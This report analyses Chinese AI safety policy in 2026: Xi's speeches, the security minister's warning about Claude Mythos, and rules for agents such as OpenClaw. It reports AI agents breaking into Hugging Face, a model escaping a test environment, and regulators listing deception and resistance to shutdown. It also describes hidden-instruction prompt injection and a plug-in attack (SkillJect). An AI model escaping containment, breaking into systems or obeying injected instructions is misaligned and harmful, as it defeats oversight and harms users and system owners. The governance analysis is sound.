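The January session covered quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and AI in robots. On risk, the official readout, which the American think tank CSIS has translated, includes only a need to "guard against related risks". The remark about technology going out of control became public months later, when the party's theory journal *Qiushi* printed the full speech, Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026). Yu Xiaohui of CAICT was the expert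 who briefed the Politburo that day. CAICT's report that month ranked loss of control over AI a medium-to-low priority.

On 8 July Xi addressed the country's scientists. In the text printed by Hubei Daily (2026), he said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". In the same passage of the speech, Xi also asked for China to have a bigger say in international rules. His five earlier points were about organising research, linking it to industry, training young scientists, spending money well and judging results.

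Xi mentioned monitoring, early warning and emergency response in all three speeches. He also applied this formula to fusion power and mobile networks, so it is weak evidence of what he fears from AI in particular. The reference to losing control of AI was new in Shanghai. Xi made it to a largely foreign audience, nine days after leaving it out of a speech to Chinese scientists.

This pattern fits the explanation that China talks about AI safety to improve its standing abroad. The January speech is evidence against that explanation. Xi first warned of technology getting out of control there, behind closed doors, and the party left the remark out of the readout, so the warning was probably not meant to impress foreigners.

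### What kind of control?

Arcesati doubts that China's leaders are worried about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. She suspects they are concerned more broadly with preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Her main evidence is an essay in *Qiushi*.

The essay is Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain humanity's tool", 2026), a commentary written under a pen name. *Qiushi* dates it 15 July, two days before the speech in Shanghai. Wen fears that people will stop judging for themselves and submit to whatever an algorithm produces. Wen argues that people become "data nodes" once AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and the public can neither understand nor challenge it. The commentary draws on Marx's view that machines should extend human abilities and on Confucius's remark that a gentleman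 is not a utensil.

In this account, the algorithm does what its owner wants, and people gradually give up control because doing so is convenient. To address this, Wen proposes clearer laws, ethics reviews from research through to use, accountability for companies, and public education about how algorithms work. These measures would not help an engineer find out whether a model was deceiving its testers. The term "loss of control" does not appear in the essay.

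Wen wrote before the Shanghai speech of 17 July and quoted the 8 July speech, so the essay is not conclusive evidence of what Xi meant in Shanghai. But official explanations after the Shanghai speech were similar to Wen's. People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, ran a series on the questions Xi had posed, beginning with how people should live with machines that think. Zhu Konglin, interviewed for the series, acknowledged that AI can produce results nobody fully foresees, but said that the danger lay in how people and machines interact and that AI must serve people and never rule them. Two days later, a columnist in the newspaper worried about students who let AI do their thinking.

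Arcesati herself raises the best evidence against her doubt, which is that Xi may have meant flaws in the models when he spoke of "inherent" risks. That would bring him closer to what safety researchers worry about. In September, TC260 did list deception and resistance to shutdown among the intrinsic risks of models. But by then OpenAI had traced the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to its own agents, so the list is better evidence of what regulators learned over the summer than of what Xi had in mind.

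Visitors to the conference had different impressions. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, calls Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and says a leading safety researcher joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still described safety as security and control of information, and he found that loss of control was largely absent from AI companies' priorities. The two men probably heard from different people, since Triolo's account focuses on institutes that test models. Neither account shows what Xi thinks, but Graylin's suggests that the regulators had not changed their priorities by July. Arcesati's doubt therefore seems justified as a reading of the speech, but less so as a forecast of what regulators would soon write.

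### A new posture, or stricter tests?

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, focuses more on where safety came in the speech. She writes in DigiChina that leaders used to mention it at the end of their remarks, if at all. She thinks this changed because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. While they lagged, decision-makers could treat the dangers of the underlying models as distant and regulate only their applications. A country that wants to lead also has to address the fears of others, including the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who have called for binding limits on AI. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

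By Lu's own measure, the shift is clear only in Shanghai. Safety still came last in January and on 8 July, when Xi was speaking to the people who would have to act on it. Lu also treats his call for an early-warning system as notable, but he had already asked for one in January. Trivium noticed that his tone did harden at home, though, so the shift was probably not only diplomatic.

In the forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium says she expects more testing of what models can do before release, and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Xi called for laws but did not mention testing before release, and the monitoring, warning and emergency response he asked for could all begin after a model is in use. Schaefer's forecast may still be right, since it draws on her knowledge of how Beijing regulates as well as on the speech.

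Someone would also need the power to run the tests. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable evaluator in the country. Its OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks, and it trains large models itself, so its staff know how such systems fail. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand a company's model before launch, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. It also competes with the companies whose models it would judge.

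Schaefer's reading of Xi on open source, that he was not ready to abandon it, is closer to his words. She thinks his reasons are commercial and political, since free Chinese models can make developers around the world dependent on Chinese technology while there is no cheap, open American alternative. Trivium China nevertheless expects possible controls on the release of model weights (*Regulating open source*, 2026), and the press was already reporting that Beijing might restrict exports of its best models.

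### How a leader's phrase becomes policy

The speech of 8 July shows how the process begins. Premier Li Qiang, who chaired the meeting, told the audience to study Xi's words and carry them out. A week later *Qiushi* published Wen Ping's essay, which included the line about the double-edged sword. After Shanghai, People's Daily explained Xi's questions. Ministries and standards bodies can then put Xi's words into plans, budgets and eventually rules, with considerable freedom to decide what those words require.

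Xi's phrase about "core technologies" led to a policy and then to products. In 2018, within weeks of American sanctions against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, he told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for such technologies. Kristy Loke, another of Graylin's co-authors, recounts how this set off a debate about which parts of the chip supply chain to bring home. China settled on making the most important technologies domestically while keeping ties with innovators abroad. Eight years later, Huawei showed a computing system in Shanghai that links up to 8,192 of its own AI chips. China is still some way from its goal, since Chinese companies train their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware that they access through partners overseas.

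The party's July 2024 call for an AI safety supervision system has led to guidance, voluntary tests and working groups, but not to a single regulator for the most advanced models or a general AI law. In September 2026 the state security minister was still asking for a system to control AI risks.

Officials' incentives are one likely reason for the difference. According to Graylin and colleagues, superiors assess local leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A chip factory helps with the first three. A rule that delays a model may help with stability, but it can hurt a leader's results on the other three. Xi's remarks on loss of control do not change these incentives, and his remarks on open source and growth reinforce them.

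### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi presented the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a milestone in the history of AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had signed its founding agreement in Shanghai the day before, and the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. The 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba, but no major Western democracy.

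Alongside the organisation, Xi announced what China would give developing countries over five years:

- 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars
- AI cooperation centres with six groupings, among them the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries

None of this concerns the safety of AI models. Xi said the organisation would promote AI development and governance, but he gave it no task such as testing models or reporting incidents. Graylin describes it as a project to build infrastructure and skills in poorer countries, and it had not yet produced a substantive work programme when he wrote.

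The organisation is good evidence that China wants to gain standing through AI, but weaker evidence that it talks about safety for that purpose. At a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva earlier in July, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first in their submissions, while governments ranked building their own capacity first. A Chinese diplomat recruiting members would therefore do better to offer training and computing power than to warn about loss of control. If the safety language is meant for foreigners, it is more likely aimed at Western researchers and governments, but no major Western government joined the organisation.

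Graylin thinks China wants the organisation to set standards and make members dependent on it before the United Nations' process produces anything binding, but that its programme could still fit alongside the United Nations' plans. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina expects the offer to appeal to countries without leading AI companies, though she doubts Beijing would put respect for other cultures before its political preferences. Trivium is cautious about the project because China has launched and abandoned similar bodies before.

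### What Xi left open

Xi gave numbers and a deadline for his promises to developing countries, but neither for the measures against loss of control. He did not say what a model would have to do, or be able to do, before its developer must stop. He named no agency to monitor models, issue warnings or take charge in an emergency, and he set no date for the laws.

He also addressed the passage on risk to all countries, as one of four "observations" on what they should do together. He described China as already "continuously improving" its laws, policies and ethical principles. A minister could read that as an order to do more or as approval of the ministry's existing work.

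Xi also did not say when safety should outweigh development. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Trivium reads the speech as placing stability above any near-term gain, but the Chinese text uses the phrase "equal weight", which does not support that ranking.

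## Claude Mythos and the state security minister's warning about American models

Two months after Xi spoke in Shanghai without naming any AI system, his minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American ones. One of them, Claude Mythos, had worried Chinese security experts since the spring, partly because of its capabilities and partly because they could not get access to it.

### A model that China could not get

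In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said the model would destabilise cybersecurity too much to be released publicly. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments from June, the model was different because AI was beginning to find, repair and exploit software flaws by itself. That ability helps defenders as much as attackers, so it mattered a lot who received the model first.

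Anthropic gave a limited version of Claude Mythos to a small group for defensive work, including the US government and people who maintain open-source software, and later added 150 organisations. The European Union's cyber agency was not invited until about June. According to ChinaFile, Chinese officials also sought access but did not get it.

An organisation that has such a model can find and repair flaws in its own systems before anyone else finds them. Without one, it keeps those flaws and has to assume that others may know about them. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, guessed that a Chinese laboratory might have a comparable model in about nine months. He suggested that by then the rest of the world might have repaired its systems, leaving China's the easiest for criminals to attack. This scenario is probably too gloomy for software used worldwide, since an American supplier's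 repairs normally reach Chinese customers too. It is more plausible for software that only Chinese organisations use, which Beijing has been encouraging them to adopt.

On June 12 the US Commerce Department restricted access more broadly, imposing export controls that blocked foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, just days after their release. RANE, a risk intelligence company, links the decision to a report from Amazon that researchers had got around Mythos 5's guardrails. The block lasted some weeks.

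The cutoff changed little for Chinese researchers, who already had no legal way to use Mythos. But it showed that Washington could cut off foreign users of an American model within days, which is the risk TC260 had in mind when it listed dependence on foreign suppliers.

### Alarm and shrugs in the spring

Chinese cybersecurity companies discussed Mythos quite openly. According to ChinaFile, they admitted that nobody can repair every flaw and that Chinese defenders had no comparable tools to answer an attack by AI agents. One of the largest, 360 Security Technology, was already working on AI that finds and exploits flaws. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said that the winners would be those who used agents and computing power to build "a new generation of offensive and defensive systems". Zhou had a commercial interest in saying this because he sells such systems. Still, he concluded from Mythos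 that China should build something similar, and did not argue that anyone should hold such models back.

The government said little in public. The best account of its thinking comes from two American specialists, Matt Sheehan and Julian Gewirtz, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, published as Xi and Donald Trump began their May summit in Beijing. Gewirtz is a former senior director for China on the White House's National Security Council.

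Sheehan said AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda before Mythos, but Beijing had not settled on a position. In September 2025 he asked people involved in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They told him they were thinking about these risks and did not yet know what they thought.

After Mythos, Sheehan heard conflicting reports from people who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy. Some officials played the model down as another cyber problem like those they had handled for years. Others seemed shaken and wanted to talk about it. Sheehan did not claim to know which group the leadership agreed with. He thought the Americans, rather than the Chinese, were pushing to put AI on the summit's agenda.

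The official texts of those months treated AI as part of a larger rivalry. On 15 April Chen published a long essay in *Qiushi* on the threats facing China. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists six, including separatism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that Chen's essay described the military use of AI as an important front in that contest. In June a commentary in People's Daily called AI a key variable for national security.

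### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's article on AI appeared on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the CAC. Its title translates roughly as "Build a comprehensive AI security barrier and promote the healthy and orderly development of AI". The opening, which the Chinese business magazine Caixin reprinted in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. Chen then sets out six risks in the Chinese text:

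| Risk, in Chen's order | What he describes |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use fake video, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict |
| Cyber attack and defence | New models make it faster and cheaper to find flaws in software and develop malware |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies gather data with AI; Chinese users give sensitive material to foreign AI services; open-source agents can expose their users |
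| Technological monopoly | Certain countries use blacklists, export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, corrupted data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, and laws that lag behind |
| Warfare | AI moves from a supporting part to a key one, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

Under the second heading, he says Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in which AI fights AI. He writes that some countries and organisations can now carry out complex attacks quickly, and that this seriously endangers China's critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that services such as energy, transport and finance depend on.

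Stan (2026) points out in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen gives no example of an attack. Chen is therefore warning about what the models make possible, and he does not claim that anyone has used them against China. China Daily's English account of the article left out the names of both models. It appeared eight days before Xi and Trump were due to meet in Washington.

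Most of the list is older than Mythos. Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* describes an earlier article for the same magazine, in which Chen warned of attacks on infrastructure, data leaks and AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to manipulate what a population believes. He considered online rumours the most common hazard. Cai reported in the South China Morning Post that Chen's ministry had also listed cyberattacks, leaks and manipulated data as dangers of AI, at a time when ChatGPT was the obvious example.

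In September 2025, Chen listed foreign pressure first. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that he called the suppression of China's cyber technology industry, and efforts to block its international cooperation, the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. A year later, he listed foreign technology controls fourth, two places below cyberattack. This is weak evidence that his priorities changed, because the 2025 article was about cybersecurity in general and Chen does not present either list as a ranking. The clearer change is that he had earlier warned about AI in cyberattacks in general terms, and now he named two products.

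### What the minister asks for

Chen proposes seven measures, listed here in the order given by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News in *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026). The first is the party's leadership, including its control of the internet and of data. The second is closer coordination between departments. The third is a supervision platform that would monitor AI risks and give early warning, with regular safety guides for companies and government bodies. The other four are more technological innovation, better laws, new ways of mobilising the public, and deeper international cooperation.

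The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) that Chen's measure on innovation calls for more research on the basic principles of AI, on computing chips and on the software for building and using models. He also asks for shared pools of data and a national network of computing centres. These steps would largely address his fourth risk, since China would make for itself what other countries refuse to sell.

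The laws and reviews matter more for AI companies. China Daily reports that Chen called for stronger security reviews and faster progress on laws covering AI research and development as well as use. A law on research could apply to unreleased models, which the filing rules for chatbots do not cover. A security review could stop a dangerous model, but only if the reviewers have the power to refuse it and know what to test for.

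Chen plainly thinks advanced models can threaten China, but the seven measures do not include slowing development. He wants the country to watch such models more closely and to have more of its own.

### The "coordinated play"

That same weekend, three heads of American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, spoke in favour of slowing the development of frontier models. CNA reports that the Chinese state press rejected the idea within two days.

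The Global Times, a nationalist party newspaper, published its editorial on 13 September, the day of Chen's article. It accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and a monopoly on regulation. On 14 September, China Daily called the executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the proposed coordination to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said a global safety framework without China was "not quite global". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the same day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI.

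Most of this criticism is about the Americans' motives, which do not show whether the danger is real. Anthropic could gain from a slowdown and still be right that one is needed. China Daily's complaint about the guest list is stronger. Three American companies can coordinate, but they cannot bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and China has little reason to accept limits it had no part in writing. Beijing also had grounds for suspicion after Mythos, because two of the companies asking for restraint had built the models that Chen now described as a danger to China, and a general slowdown might leave them ahead.

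The Global Times editorial did not deny that AI could escape human control, and argued that excluding China from innovation would make this more likely. Its hostility was therefore directed at the people proposing the remedy and the terms they offered.

Some Chinese experts, including Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, share the fear behind the American calls. But their earlier warnings do not amount to support for Amodei's proposal, because someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still distrust a slowdown organised by American companies.

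The two sides also disagree about who should monitor AI developers. Anthropic wants independent monitors inside AI companies, while Chinese officials would rather rely on duties for developers, state-backed standards and security assessments. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed such monitors, although its standards let developers hire outside assessors and include a role for outside experts in testing open models.

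### Foreign attack or dangerous technology?

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks Chen's article shows that Beijing sees foreign models as a direct threat and treats AI safety as a contest, with little sense that it is a problem all people share. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal relays his comments from the New York Times in *中國國安部長警告* (2026). Gao thinks Chen was signaling before the September talks with Washington that China would not trade its political security or its control over data for an international safety agreement.

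The six risks fit his reading well. They do not include AI escaping human control, and five of them involve an opponent: hostile propagandists, hackers, spies, foreign governments that restrict technology, or an enemy in war. The sixth, on social governance, is mainly about faults in AI itself, and Chen writes there about bias and unclear responsibility.

Chen's job explains part of this. The Ministry of State Security looks for foreign spies and subversion, so its minister would probably see AI in those terms whatever the rest of the government thought. The CAC, which published his article, has different concerns. One of its officials, Wang Lihong, warned of sandbox escapes twelve days before the article appeared, and version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes cases of deception and resistance to shutdown, came out the day after it.

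Worries about AI itself also go beyond worries about America. The best-known break-outs happened at American companies, but in August Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, also got out of a British test environment, so a regulator would have trouble blaming the problem on American carelessness alone.

Sheehan and Gewirtz disagree about why Chinese officials have seemed less concerned than Americans about terrorists using AI to make weapons. Sheehan tentatively suggests that the party feels far more besieged by the United States than by foreign terrorist groups. When officials do worry about terrorists, they mostly have domestic ones in mind. Gewirtz called this "a bad take", saying that the party plans for the worst more than any other government he can think of. He thinks its officials simply doubted that AI added much to what weapon-makers could already do, and that this belief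 may be changing.

If Sheehan is right, Chinese officials will worry about a more capable model mainly when an American company or agency controls it. If Gewirtz is right, they will worry about any clearly dangerous model, including a Chinese one. Chen's article gives some support to both explanations. He names only American models, but he also warns that they lower the skill and money an attacker needs. That matters most for criminals and small groups, since a powerful state already has both.

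The Chinese government's decisions support Gao's reading more than speeches do. Gewirtz pointed out in ChinaTalk that Chinese regulators had stopped the country's AI laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted, because dependence on an American supplier gives Washington leverage. Beijing has therefore been willing to slow Chinese companies down in a race it wants them to win in order to reduce that dependence. Its fear of losing control over AI has so far led mainly to frameworks, guidelines and voluntary tests, which hold companies back much less.

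### Restraint or a faster race

Mythos gave China reasons both to speed up and to be careful, and it is not known which the leadership finds more convincing.

The argument for developing AI quickly gained ground first. Defenders need advanced AI if attackers have it, and Chinese defenders could not get the American version. One contributor to ChinaFile saw both worry about China's cyber defences and new urgency to develop comparable offensive abilities at home. RANE assessed that by July Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents that month, because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. This helped Chinese developers argue that defenders benefit from open-weight models, which they can inspect and adapt, though attackers can adapt these models too.

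A Chinese model of this strength could also be used against China. Schneider expects the authorities to start testing models for more than disloyal answers once someone uses a cheap domestic one to attack Chinese targets. Gewirtz expects AI to follow a similar path to China's internet companies. Officials left those companies mostly alone as long as they censored their users, but cracked down on the whole sector after recognising the financial and social risks.

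Sheehan describes the pattern as "control, harness, govern". Officials first get political speech under control, then spread the technology through the economy, and only then deal with its wider effects. For AI, he dates the first phase from 2021 to 2023. The "AI+" policy belongs to the second, and he sees the April 2026 rule on human-like AI services as the start of the third. If he is right, Mythos arrived just as the government was becoming ready to regulate more than speech. But Sheehan also thinks Chinese companies are far behind American laboratories in testing for the most serious risks, partly because existing rules take up so much of their effort. Officials who wanted to hold back a dangerous model might therefore lack the test results to recognise it.

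Beijing has delayed AI products before. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products once the rules took effect in August. The delay applied to public release, not training, and the rules were mainly about content. The episode shows that companies will wait when the regulator wants them to, but it isn't evidence that the regulator would delay a model for being too good at breaking into computers.

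Chen's article does not show whether Xi or the Politburo has considered that question. A People's Daily commentary on 1 December called safety and controllability an important precondition for the high-quality development of AI, a position that cautious and impatient officials could both accept. The most concrete plan to follow Mythos was to restrict exports of the most advanced Chinese models. Reuters reported in July that officials had met Chinese AI companies to discuss this measure, which could keep the models from users abroad without requiring anyone in China to slow down.

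## OpenClaw and the rules for AI agents

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that operates a computer on its user's behalf. Unlike Claude Mythos, which Chinese companies could not get, anyone in China could install it, and it spread quickly in early 2026. The authorities issued a first warning in February and a policy on agents in May, and by late July they had approved work on a mandatory national standard.

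### Warnings about a lobster

OpenClaw needs broad permissions to work. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, lists permission to run system commands, read local files, call outside services and install extensions. Many people who wanted the "little lobster", as Chinese users call it, did not know how to set it up, and strangers on social media offered to install it for a fee. The university warned that some of these strangers might also install a back door. It said more than 340,000 OpenClaw installations worldwide were exposed to the open internet.

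MIIT, the industry ministry, warned on 5 February that it had found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings, which left them open to cyberattacks and data breaches, according to StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks*. TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) reports that on 10 March the national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, criticised OpenClaw's weak default settings and warned of stolen credentials, accidental deletion of data and malicious plug-ins. About a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which added that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. Posts about the manual drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to AI Safety in China.

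| Danger | What officials described | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | Passwords, access keys and business data become exposed | Weak settings, or a thief |
| Manipulation | Hidden instructions on a web page redirect the agent; a plug-in contains malicious code; someone uses the agent to spread false information | An attacker |
| Faulty action | The agent misreads an instruction and deletes emails or business records | The agent's own error |
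| Loss of control | An intruder takes over the computer through the agent | An attacker |

In the last row, the user loses control to a hacker. None of these warnings describes an agent that resists its user. Faulty action is the only risk that starts with the AI itself, and even then the agent is trying to do what someone asked.

The worry about manipulation was well founded. China's vulnerability database recorded 111 flaws linked to OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*, and another state centre found many counterfeit plug-ins containing Trojans. *SkillJect*, a paper that AI Safety in China summarises, describes an attack that hides malicious code in a plug-in's helper scripts and triggers it with innocent-looking instructions in the documentation. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four language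 models, compared with 11% for a cruder version.

Officials issued guidance rather than a ban. CNCERT addressed ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers separately, and TC260 drafted a practice guide that covers OpenClaw from installation to removal. Officials probably held back partly because Chinese businesses were already building on the software. Tuya Smart, a cloud platform company, told Xinhua that it had given its entire workforce "digital employees" based on modified versions of OpenClaw.

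### The May 2026 policy

On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and MIIT issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' autonomy and wide permissions had led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控). The official also presented the policy as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" programme, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027.

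Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives an English translation. Its clauses cover the following:

| Clause | Subject | What the agencies want |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic technology | Better models, training data, memory and co-operation between agents |
| 2 | Tools | Software to detect, intervene in, block and recover from non-compliant behaviour |
| 3 | Standards | A full system of standards, with mandatory ones in healthcare, transport, media and public security |
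| 4 | Networks | Registration and digital identities for agents; research on compliant payments |
| 5 | Values and ethics | No spreading of harmful values; protection of minors and the elderly from emotional dependence |
| 6 | Decisions | Clear limits on what an agent may decide; the user keeps the final say |
| 7 | Behaviour | Built-in rules, guardrails and traceable records |
| 8 | Security of the agent | Protection against poisoned data, tampering, software flaws and "loss of operational control" |
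| 9 | Supply chain | Security for models, plug-ins and outside services; early warnings about flaws |
| 10 | Misuse | Human review and blocking; prevention of automated attacks and fraud |
| 11 | Grading | Filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors; self-assessment for low-risk uses |
| 12 | Outside services | Third-party testing, monitoring and certification |
| 13–14 | Self-regulation | Industry rules and voluntary credit ratings for companies |

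The rest of the document promotes 19 kinds of use for agents, from scientific research and energy to education and healthcare. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer cited in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks the document is aimed mainly at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which need to know the rules before they run pilots and build infrastructure. On this reading, the safety clauses help adoption by giving cautious organisations rules they can cite to justify using agents.

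Clause 8 ends a list of technical security problems with "loss of operational control", which the agencies do not define. The term could mean that an agent keeps spending after its task has ended, or that its owner cannot switch it off. The other problems on the list suggest that it means a fault engineers can prevent with better security.

Suppose an agent starts deleting customer records by mistake. With the four abilities in clause 2, monitoring software detects the unusual number of deletions, a person pauses the task, the system withdraws the agent's access to the database, and engineers restore the records from a backup. The Chinese wording, in a bilingual text from the newsletter Sinocism, applies these steps to 非合规行为, behaviour that does not comply with the rules. That covers deliberate evasion as well as error, provided a rule forbids the behaviour.

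Clause 6 sorts decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about and overrule even the decisions an agent makes alone. The agencies do not say how an agent that makes hundreds of decisions a minute should inform the user, or whether a user can overrule a decision that has already taken effect.

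The document has little legal force. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by Chinese lawyers on the legal site Mondaq, describes it as a policy that shows where regulators are heading. The document sets no penalties, and many of its clauses begin with "research", "explore" or "encourage". Clause 2 does not specify who must provide the four abilities, although Outlook India describes them as a requirement on developers. Clause 11 comes closest to a command, and it requires regulators to act "in accordance with" other laws and standards. A company would therefore face legal consequences only if it also broke one of those laws or standards.

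### From a research report to a mandatory standard

TC260 had meanwhile worked out which standards agents would need. Its 90-page research report identifies 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action. It proposes eight standards, six of them priorities for the next one to two years. The first is a general security framework, which AI Safety in China considers the most likely to appear soon. The other priorities include testing and evaluation, secure connections between agents, co-operation among several agents, and the classification of applications by security risk. Putting the framework first makes sense because testers need agreed terms and requirements before they can decide whether an agent passes.

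Most of the 11 threats are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would be useful against an agent that resisted human control.

Standards for connecting agents came sooner. *智能體互聯國家標準發布* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service etnet, reported in June on seven national standards for how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find each other and use tools. The standards are guidance documents. Etnet also reported that in July the organisers of a Beijing meeting issued the first 2,000 or so identity codes, each meant to make one agent traceable. China's market regulator plans to make the identity-code standard mandatory at a suitable time and to speed up work on standards for auditing agents and for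 transactions between them.

The mandatory standard on agent safety is a separate project. In July the national standards authority approved a plan for *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求), according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), an article from People's Posts and Telecommunications News. The CAC is in charge, and CNCERT, which warned about OpenClaw, leads the drafting with China Mobile and the China Electronics Standardization Institute.

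Approval of a plan is an early stage. The drafters still have to write a text, publish it for comment and get it through review, and the July announcement gave no dates for these steps. According to the announcement, the standard will apply to agent products and services for the public and will turn general red lines into technical requirements that a laboratory can test. The article names leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention as the main threats. Regulators could then use the standard in supervision and in deciding which products may enter the market.

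The article calls this the world's first mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI has also said it would be the first of its kind, though his organisation is connected to the system he describes, as a member of TC260's AI safety working group. The claim is plausible if it is limited to mandatory national standards specifically for agent safety, because other governments already have broader binding laws that can apply to agents, such as the European Union's AI Act.

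Being first matters to China for reasons other than safety. The same article says that influence over the rules has become a core part of competitiveness, and presents the standard as a way to gain it abroad. That month the CAC also published an initiative on the global governance of agents, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina. That principle would let China promote its own approach without asking other governments to copy its political controls. The standards for connecting agents may be adopted more widely, because a foreign company whose agents have to work with Chinese ones will need compatible technology. Their promoters have already produced an English translation and plan Russian and Arabic versions.

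### An agent that pays the bills

A furniture maker might let an agent pay its suppliers. The agent would read invoices as they arrive by email, match them with orders and send payment instructions to the bank. A fraudster could then send an invoice containing a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's account number.

The May policy rarely says who must carry out a clause, but its subject matter suggests this division of duties:

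| Who | Likely duty | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | Build guardrails, test the agent against hidden instructions, and provide a way to block it | 2, 7, 8 |
| Suppliers of plug-ins and outside services | Keep their components secure and pass on warnings about flaws | 9 |
| The furniture maker | Decide which payments the agent may make alone, limit its permissions and keep records | 6, 7 |
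| The finance manager who uses the agent | Approve the larger or unusual payments | 6 |
| The CAC and the financial regulator | Decide whether this use is sensitive enough for filing, testing or recall | 11 |

The last decision could go either way, because paying invoices is both finance, which is a sensitive sector, and office work, which the agencies count among the low-risk uses. If the regulators treat it as office work, the furniture maker can largely assess itself.

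The mandatory standard might not settle the matter either. It would clearly cover a payments agent that a company offers to the public, but probably not one that the furniture maker builds for its own finance department, even though the fraud would work the same way.

Once the money has gone, someone must bear the loss. The lawyers on Mondaq expect disputes over whether the agent had valid authority, and over apparent agency, the doctrine that a company can be bound by someone who seemed to act for it. A company that cannot show who authorised the payment may lose for lack of evidence, so the records in clause 7 are valuable even without a legal duty to keep them. Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) reports that Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, told a security conference that responsibility for agents that sign contracts or make transactions is still an open problem.

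Human approval would not necessarily have stopped the fraud. The lawyers describe a case in which an agent misled by a forged invoice recommends an "urgent payment" and a manager who trusts its explanation approves it. Human approval protects a company only if the person has time to check and a source of information other than the agent. A daily spending limit at the bank is more dependable, because the bank's software enforces it whatever explanation the agent gives.

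### What would count as controlling an agent?

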